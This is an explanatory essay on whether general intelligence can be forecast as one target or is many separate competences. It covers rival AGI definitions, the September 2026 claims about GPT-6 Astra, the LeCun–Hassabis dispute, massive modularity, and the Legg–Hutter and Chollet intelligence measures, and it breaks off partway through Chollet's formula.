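# Is general intelligence one thing that can be forecast, or many separate competences?

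## What general intelligence and AGI are taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, in contrast to a narrow system, such as a chess program, which does one kind of thing. The term became popular among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained that it caught on because some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess, at which Deep Blue famously beat Garry Kasparov, and they wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Psychologists had been arguing about general intelligence for much longer. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many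 psychologists attribute this to a single underlying ability, while others doubt that any such ability exists.

Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, warned that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they expected AGI to bring, while AI researchers still disagreed about what the term meant, or whether it meant anything coherent.

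### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without saying which definition he meant. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a contractual trigger, but Brockman pointed out that this was no longer so. In an interview before the launch, reported in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* (卜), he thought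 the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra, or the next.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang had also declared AGI in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post left out that test, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. On an earnings call in late August, days before the post, he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Limiting AGI to certain tasks is odd, because the word "general" is meant to rule out that restriction.

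Others disagreed at once. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that, although the models were astounding, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He was using a widely cited definition, under which AGI must match or surpass a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. He had just asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, which is a reason to discount his testimony but does not show that he was wrong.

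AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition of AGI, a test for it or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The two camps could have agreed on every one of Astra's scores and still disagreed about AGI. If people cannot tell whether AGI has already arrived, it is unclear whether they can forecast its arrival.

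### How developers build a model like Astra

Astra is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous, varied collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to steer it towards the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining combined with reinforcement learning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

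### Four meanings of "general"

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "general", which runs together four ideas.

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does them. The two vary independently. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares only about breadth can therefore hold that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued this in a 2023 essay, because the language models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas concedes that predicting the next word is a single task, but argues that doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that the range of possible requests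 becomes open-ended.

Many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that is both broad and better than humans. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who championed the term before companies adopted it, distinguishes breadth from superhuman ability. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. He and his colleagues always expected machines to pass it.

A third idea is the ability to learn new tasks. A system might do ten thousand things because its makers trained it on each of them, and then fail at the next one. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models fall short by this standard because they have had to take in the entire internet. In his view, a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on everything a given model can do, because Bach is asking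 how much experience the model needed to learn it. Some benchmarks are meant to test this ability by putting a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra did very well on one of them, ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, cautions against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The fourth idea is ability in every possible environment. Theorists have a precise version, universal intelligence, which means good performance across all the environments a computer could simulate, including worlds unlike ours. Humans fall far short of this. An argument that no system can be good at everything may therefore be sound without ruling out human-like breadth, so it matters which of the two a critic of "general intelligence" means.

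### Three definitions and one model

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." This definition sets the breadth at most work, with tasks weighted by what people pay for them, and the level at better than human. It also requires autonomy, but it requires learning only as far as jobs do.

Astra does not clearly meet this standard. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, credited the model with major advances in operating computers and in rapid learning, but found no public evidence that it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI stopped short of officially calling Astra AGI. The verdict also depends partly on whether "work" includes physical work such as building, nursing and cooking, which is economically valuable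 but which a language model does not do on its own.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. One scale separates narrow systems from general ones. The other grades performance in six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Competent, expert and virtuoso correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues deliberately graded systems on what they can do, regardless of how they do it.

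An "emerging" AGI is "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT qualified in 2023, so Astra does too. It is harder to say how much higher Astra belongs, because the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, or how to compare its performance with that of humans. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks remained an open research problem. The scheme improves the vocabulary by keeping breadth distinct from level of performance, but two careful users could still place the same model at different levels.

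Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he requires AGI to have the full cognitive range of the human brain and to be capable of original thought. To test for original thought, he has proposed an "Einstein Test", which gives a system all the scientific knowledge that humanity had before 1901 and checks whether it derives, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. In October 2026, more than a month after Astra's release, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which implies that Astra did not meet his standard.

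The Einstein Test cannot be given to Astra, because its training data covers relativity. Someone would have to train a new model only on texts that predate the theory. Nearly every human who ever lived would fail the test. It measures only the highest level of ability, in one science, so it fits poorly with a definition that starts from the range of ordinary human cognition.

Astra is therefore an AGI of at least the lowest grade on DeepMind's scale, unproven as one under OpenAI's charter, and some years short of one by Hassabis's standard. These judgements also depend on what counts as "one model". Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Independent experts had not yet scrutinised the proof, but if it is correct, it looks like original thought. However, a stronger internal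 model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society rightly concluded that abilities several systems show together do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

### What a forecast needs

A forecasting target is well defined if observers agree on when it has occurred and small changes in its wording do not change its date much. The first crewed landing on Mars meets both conditions. People will know when it happens, and changing "lands on Mars" to "walks on Mars" would move the date by only hours or days.

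AGI publicly failed the first condition in September 2026, and its ability to meet the second is just as doubtful. 程 reports that Hassabis requires the full range of human cognition, while Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that he requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system with one stubborn weakness could meet the "broad" standard years before the "full" one, though the two words look nearly synonymous in a news report. Definitions also differ on whether AGI must act in the physical world. An old proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell recounts that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.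 Each of these changes brings the date of AGI forward without any progress in AI.

One remedy is to write the test down. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of the generality in AGI. Their standard is a well-educated adult, who they suppose can master a new video game within hours, laugh at the right moments in a film and write a screenplay of Oscar calibre, though few such adults could write the screenplay. The list leaves less room for dispute, but somebody still has to judge the screenplay. Huang's test, building a billion-dollar company, is more precise. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called it "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business, which would be easy to recognise. But a firm can reach that value by doing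 one thing extremely well, so passing this test would be weaker evidence of generality. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus face the same trade-off between precision and generality whenever they write resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as answered.

A vague forecast can still be useful. Bauschard compares Brockman's claim to talk of a smartphone era, which began before any phone had all of today's features. Nobody can name the day it began, but that hardly matters because the main features arrived within a few years of one another. The same might be true of AGI. If the abilities in the rival definitions arrive close together, a forecaster can be roughly right without specifying which one is meant. If they arrive decades apart, "AGI by 2030" has no settled meaning until someone specifies the ability. How far apart they arrive depends on how intelligence is structured,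 so wording the definition more carefully can't settle the question.

There are three competing views of general intelligence. The specialist view is that all intelligence, including human intelligence, suits a limited range of tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." The generalist view is that generality is a real property that systems have to different degrees, so it makes sense to ask how much of it machines will have by a given year. The no-single-target view is that the term AGI covers several separate things, so forecasters should name the capability or effect they mean. One such effect is a rise in real interest rates, which is where Halperin would look for signs of AI-driven growth.

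## The view that all intelligence is specialized

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Two months later, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argued that humans are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists, and that AI researchers should stop aiming at generality.

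### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think the two usual reasons for calling human intelligence general are circular. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as plan a trip, thread a needle or follow an abstract argument. The other is that people can train for almost any job, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Both reasons, they argue, rely on a list of tasks drawn from what humans do. A list drawn from what bats do would put echolocation near the top, and humans would seem limited by comparison. This is a good objection to the claim that human abilities are general in some absolute sense, but a weak one to openly using human breadth as a yardstick, which doesn't require believing that humans are special.

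The authors write that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack ..." LeCun had made the point before, remarking in a talk covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* that the only problems we can think of are the ones we can imagine. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him adding that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine." A mind's feeling that it can tackle anything therefore seems to be weak evidence that it can. But the argument does not establish how many of the unimagined problems matter, and the authors' own examples are all problems that people have imagined. Nobody can work out the shape of a protein in their head, but biologists knew this and wanted the answer anyway, and researchers at DeepMind built the program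 AlphaFold to predict it.

Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example is chess, where they conclude that Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards. Many people regard him as the greatest human player ever, but a programmer can now build a much stronger player without much difficulty. LeCun's explanation is that strong play requires exploring an enormous tree of possible moves, and the human brain has too little memory for it. Goldfeder and colleagues connect this with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is that walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess and calculus.

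Carlsen's weakness beside a computer is evidence of how well he plays chess, though, and only slight evidence of how broad human abilities are. A decathlete may lose all ten events to specialists and still be the most versatile athlete in the stadium. Fast Company reports much the same objection from researchers who disagree with LeCun. Moravec's paradox is better evidence for the specialist view. If humans were all-purpose problem solvers, one might expect the tasks we find hardest to take the most computation. Instead, our skills roughly match what our ancestors needed to survive, as one would expect of specialists.

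### Why specialists might win

Goldfeder and colleagues also give reasons to expect specialization in any intelligent system, including machines. Ecologists have found that a generalist organism carries traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Similarly, firms that perform below some threshold disappear from markets. Goldfeder and colleagues expect buyers to neglect any AI model that is too costly or too unreliable in the domain they care about.

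However, selection favors fit to an environment, and some environments are varied. A customer who needs help with a legal question and a broken spreadsheet on the same day may be best served by one broad model. Such models, including GPT-6 Astra, are still on the market.

The argument from finite resources is more abstract. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed energy budget *E* evenly over *n* tasks. Each task receives *E/n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so a rival who spends the same budget on a few tasks will do better at those. The paper also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance across every possible problem, but the budget arithmetic does not depend on them.

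The arithmetic assumes that tasks share nothing. Suppose that learning a task on its own takes *c* units of the budget, while a common foundation takes *s* units once and reduces the amount needed for each task to *d*. Separate specialists then need *nc* units and the shared system needs *s + nd*, so sharing uses less once *n* exceeds *s/(c − d)*. Reading is such a foundation, since people learn it once and use it to study both law and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for space inside the same network. The budget argument cannot establish which effect is larger, so that has to be tested by experiment.

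Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which became the most accurate predictor of protein structure because its makers designed and trained it for that one job. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is highly unlikely to match a protein specialist, though it might if it became specialized internally, for instance by routing each query to a different part of its network. This exception makes the prediction hard to refute. If one system excelled at both jobs, its success would count as evidence of internal specialization, even though its users would call it general.

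The authors accept the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still gain from concentrating on proteins.

### Hassabis's objection

Within days of the podcast, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but his claim was about what it could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any calculation someone can specify step by step. Hassabis regards both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, so he thinks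 they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Webull reports that Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

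They are right about the counting. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer, a number with more than 300 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so stating one more or less requires writing out the whole table of answers, and no one has any use for them. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their own proposed goal for AI to tasks with "utility" in order to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, so they can't fairly count useless tasks when judging humans.

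Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is no stronger. An old home computer with unlimited memory would also be universal in this sense, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. A machine that can run any program also can't necessarily learn one from experience. His argument about chess is better. Carlsen may play imperfectly, but humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But people design aircraft, so either that range is very wide or people have adapted beyond it.

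LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 each said separately that the language models of the time were not enough for human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described them as "nowhere near" AGI. LeCun also expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", as quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. A commenter there notes that this would meet most people's definition of AGI, so a forecaster could reasonably ask LeCun when he expects it to happen.

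### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can do tasks as soon as it is switched on or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence has the widest scope. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a human scope, with a well-educated adult as their standard. These axes are useful for describing disputes like the one between Agüera y Arcas and Bach.

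They then ask whether each definition is feasible, is internally consistent and provides a clear measure of progress. None of the definitions they examine meets all three criteria.

| Definition of the goal | Test it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Pretty much any cognitive task humans can do (Hassabis) | Consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
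| A wide range of tasks at human level or above (Morris and colleagues) | Feasible | Finite resources do not allow it |
| Achieving goals in all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Feasible | Finite resources do not allow it |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The verdict on Legg and Hutter is reasonable if their definition demands strong performance everywhere. The verdict on Morris and her colleagues at DeepMind is not, because a wide range of tasks is still finite, and the share of the budget left for each task falls to zero only when the number of tasks is infinite. The definitions fail the consistency test only if "general" means "covering everything", but the word is normally used more loosely, as when a doctor who does not perform brain surgery is called a general practitioner.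 The paper responds to the complaint that this is only semantics by arguing that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that calling humans general has led researchers to the overly modest goal of imitating people. That is a fair argument for changing the name, but it gives no reason to think that human breadth is unreal.

### Adaptation speed as a substitute

The authors propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, in place of AGI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, since nobody can test an endless list of skills one by one.

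The definition that Goldfeder and colleagues propose looks much like generality under another name. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the human-centred definitions they reject, and the required level is higher because the system must be able to overtake people at every task. People also already use "general" partly to mean the ability to learn new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to that of François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, and they object mainly to his calling it general.

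Measuring learning speed also requires choosing tasks. One system might learn a new board game in a minute and a new language in a year, while another did the reverse, and someone would have to decide which was the faster learner. If systems that learn one kind of thing quickly also learn the others quickly, a single measure of speed is meaningful, and "generality" would be a natural word for it. If they don't, SAI has no more of an arrival date than AGI does. The paper also leaves "utility" undefined, so the list of useful tasks beyond human reach stays open. It rejects OpenAI's definition for much the same fault.

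Learning speed alone also has a technical problem as a measure of intelligence, because it ignores what a system already knew and how much experience it had. A system that has already trained on 500 card games will learn the next one fast, mostly because of its head start. Chollet's definition accounts for both prior knowledge and experience.

The paper also favours a particular method, systems that learn a compact internal model of the world and use it to plan. It argues that language models are unlikely to reach the same goal because errors build up as the text gets longer. LeCun has expressed this as a formula. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the probability that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.004 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never notices or repairs one.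 A model that can check and correct its work has a much better chance of success. Astra's verification of a research-level proof and its high score on ARC-AGI-3 both count against the paper's position. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar environments, which makes it fairly close to the kind of test the paper calls for. The position still has some support inside the industry. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, sees reasoning becoming steadily more general but considers learning from experience a missing ability, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026).

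### Massive modularity

Psychologists were arguing about specialized minds long before LeCun. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued that natural selection built the human mind out of many separate mechanisms, each suited to a problem that hunter-gatherers repeatedly faced. This view is called the massive-modularity thesis, and by "module" it means a part with a specialized function. *Modularity in Cognition* contrasts this meaning with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter one.

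Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because the right response to a leopard is to climb a tree, to an eagle is to look up or dive into a bush, and to a snake is to stand up and search the grass. If they had only one alarm call, the listener would not know which to do. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a jack of all trades is "necessarily a master of none", and they give three reasons why a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive.

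- Success has no common measure across domains. A general learner that discovered the cost of sex with relatives might conclude that it should avoid relatives altogether, and so fail to help them, which would be a different mistake.
- Some facts are invisible within one lifetime. By W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *C < rB*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the relative and *r* their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Nothing a person sees reveals the right amount of help, because the consequences show up only over generations.
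- Possibilities multiply. With ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion plans, and a mind with no built-in sense of what is relevant would have to consider them all.

Cosmides and Tooby allow that some mechanisms may be general, provided that specialized ones surround them. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they endorse William James's view that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, each of which adds to the problems they can solve. They say we overlook these instincts because they work so smoothly, which they call "instinct blindness". This resembles LeCun's idea of blind spots, except that he means abilities we lack.

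Others doubt that evolution must favour specialised mechanisms. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively suggests that several related selection pressures together might produce fairly general-purpose mechanisms, and that there may often be no firm line between general and specific.

Cosmides and Tooby were writing about people, but they found it hard to imagine a general computational system solving *any* of the problems our ancestors faced. Applied to AI, their thesis suggests that engineers will have to build in a lot of specialized machinery to get broad competence. Language is a difficult case for this prediction. They count language learning among our specialized adaptations, but language models learn grammar, and much else, by predicting text, without anyone programming a grammar into them.

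However, language models need vastly more text than any child hears, as one would expect of learners that start with little built in. That text also records what many generations learned, so the models are not subject to the limits of a single lifetime that Cosmides and Tooby had in mind. Their success is therefore strong evidence that general training can produce broad competence, but much weaker evidence about how human minds work.

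### Many services instead of one agent

Drawing on the advantages of specialization, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability would come from "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. Many writers on AI risk had instead expected a single agent that would improve itself until it could do everything.

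Developing a new service involves interpreting a request, designing a system, testing it, and improving it after release. AI can gradually take over these tasks too. A user who needs something new can then ask the development services to build it. The collection of services is then general because it can keep extending itself, even if no single service is. Drexler used "comprehensive" for this kind of generality, in place of the "general" in AGI. He compared the arrangement to a large company, where chemists, accountants and engineers each know their own field and merging their jobs would achieve little. He concluded that a single all-purpose agent would offer "no compelling value", though he thought somebody would probably build one anyway.

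Drexler therefore accepts generality, unlike LeCun, but attributes it to an organized group of systems. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one month after his report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In a 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he acknowledged that a single general technology was now translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought. He concluded that "generality facilitates specialization", meaning that developers start from a broad model and adapt it to a task through further training or instructions.

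His forecast of how people would organize AI has done better. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with several components have become dominant and that coordinating them is now a central concern. But he is judging his own prediction, and such systems are weaker evidence for specialization when some of their components are the same broad model in different roles. OpenAI's use of two models on the Navier–Stokes problem partly fit his pattern, but Astra is not a dedicated proof-checker.

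Some investors are still betting on variety in the models themselves. Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up that, according to Jack Clark's newsletter, aims for a world where thousands of models define the frontier.

In a world like Drexler's, developers would add AI services one task after another, and AGI would have no single arrival date. A forecaster would do better to track how much time and money it takes to add a service that nobody has built before. This is close to the speed of adaptation that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure, but it applies to an entire industry, including the people who work in it.

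## The view that generality is real and comes in degrees

Generalists accept that no mind is good at everything, but they hold that some minds can do or learn many more kinds of things than others, and that this difference is worth naming and perhaps measuring. Hassabis defended human generality by pointing to what a brain could learn in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, relies only on a comparison between two species.

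### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets humans learn a far greater variety of things than chimpanzees, which lack it or have much less of it. The two species differ this much in what they learn even though they share about 95 percent of their DNA and human brains are only about three times as large. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People have also worked out special relativity and sent probes to other planets, and evolution can't have prepared them for either.

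He admits that people are not perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the simpler problem. There are also puzzles that no general mind can solve. A computer can turn a long random string into a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code, but if the method is secure, nobody can recover the string from the hash. A tiny program that already contains the string can print it at once, so it outperforms every living scientist at this one task. Such cases don't shrink the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and neither do Carlsen's losses to chess programs.

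The argument does not depend on IQ either, because IQ measures differences among humans. Yudkowsky compares this to inventing the aeroplane. The inventor needs to know how birds fly at all, and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that ranked pigeons against one another.

Yudkowsky argues that one species can be better at many things at once because tasks that look different share hidden subproblems. Fighting with a spear and working at a forge, for example, both involve correcting fast movements as they happen, which is probably a job for the cerebellum. A species with a better cerebellum would therefore be better at both. He calls the example hugely oversimplified and says that nobody knows how many such shared factors there are.

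Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how much different tasks draw on the same abilities. An AI that can drive blue cars can very nearly drive red ones, but superhuman Go required no general ability. If most useful tasks are as closely related as driving the two cars, the abilities people associate with AGI should arrive close together, whereas developers may have to master them one at a time if most tasks are like Go.

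The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that breadth comes in degrees, but weaker evidence about its cause. Much of what people can do, including building space probes, depends on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. A specialized talent for learning from others, the sort of adaptation that Cosmides and Tooby believe in, might therefore have very broad effects. That would count against the view that breadth must come from an all-purpose reasoning ability, though humans would be just as broad.

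### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Saying that humans are more general than chimpanzees does not tell anyone by how much, or how to place a machine on the same scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a scale for any agent whatever. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics. In their set-up an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's universal intelligence is

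Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, meaning its complete rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
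- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

Environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but test-setters would mark 58 wrong. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments carry more weight.

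Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats them, can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, so it scores higher than Deep Blue, as a generalist would want.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding *K*(*μ*) requires showing that no shorter program gives the same description. A tester could try running all the shorter programs, but some run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those in advance. The tester can therefore find short descriptions but can't be sure of having found the shortest. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test for later, suggesting that testers could sample random programs as environments and use a measure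 of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine, or programming language, that runs it. Changing the machine changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But *K* is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a translator only 20 bits long can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

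Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one can choose the machine so that any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button, comes as close as one likes to the top score. Their argument uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a machine that gives this environment a very short program, the environment dominates the total score, so an agent has to follow the rule to score well. One can also choose the machine to push AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score under the original definition, as close as one likes to the bottom. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

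These machines are plainly rigged. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the choice of machine could alter agents' rankings, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly intelligent. They may well be right, but nobody has found an agreed criterion for what counts as a natural machine, so for now their expectation rests on judgement.

The weights are open to question even after someone has chosen the machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. A preference for simple hypotheses does not imply that success in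 simple environments matters more.

Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses. If so, this scale would also be of limited use for forecasting AGI, because a machine's rising score would be a poor guide to when it will match a person's breadth.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

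In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects the idea of a single absolute scale for intelligence, which he compares to physical fitness. People who do well in one sport tend to do well in others, so it makes sense to call someone fit. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they could not survive on Venus. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm.

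LeCun could agree with all of that. Unlike LeCun, Chollet treats generality as a spectrum that has to be measured over a stated scope of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to humans.

He also argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a broader learning ability to get there. A machine may have taken another route. With unlimited training data, a program that merely looks up the most similar past situation could master any video game. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each task contributes

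value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

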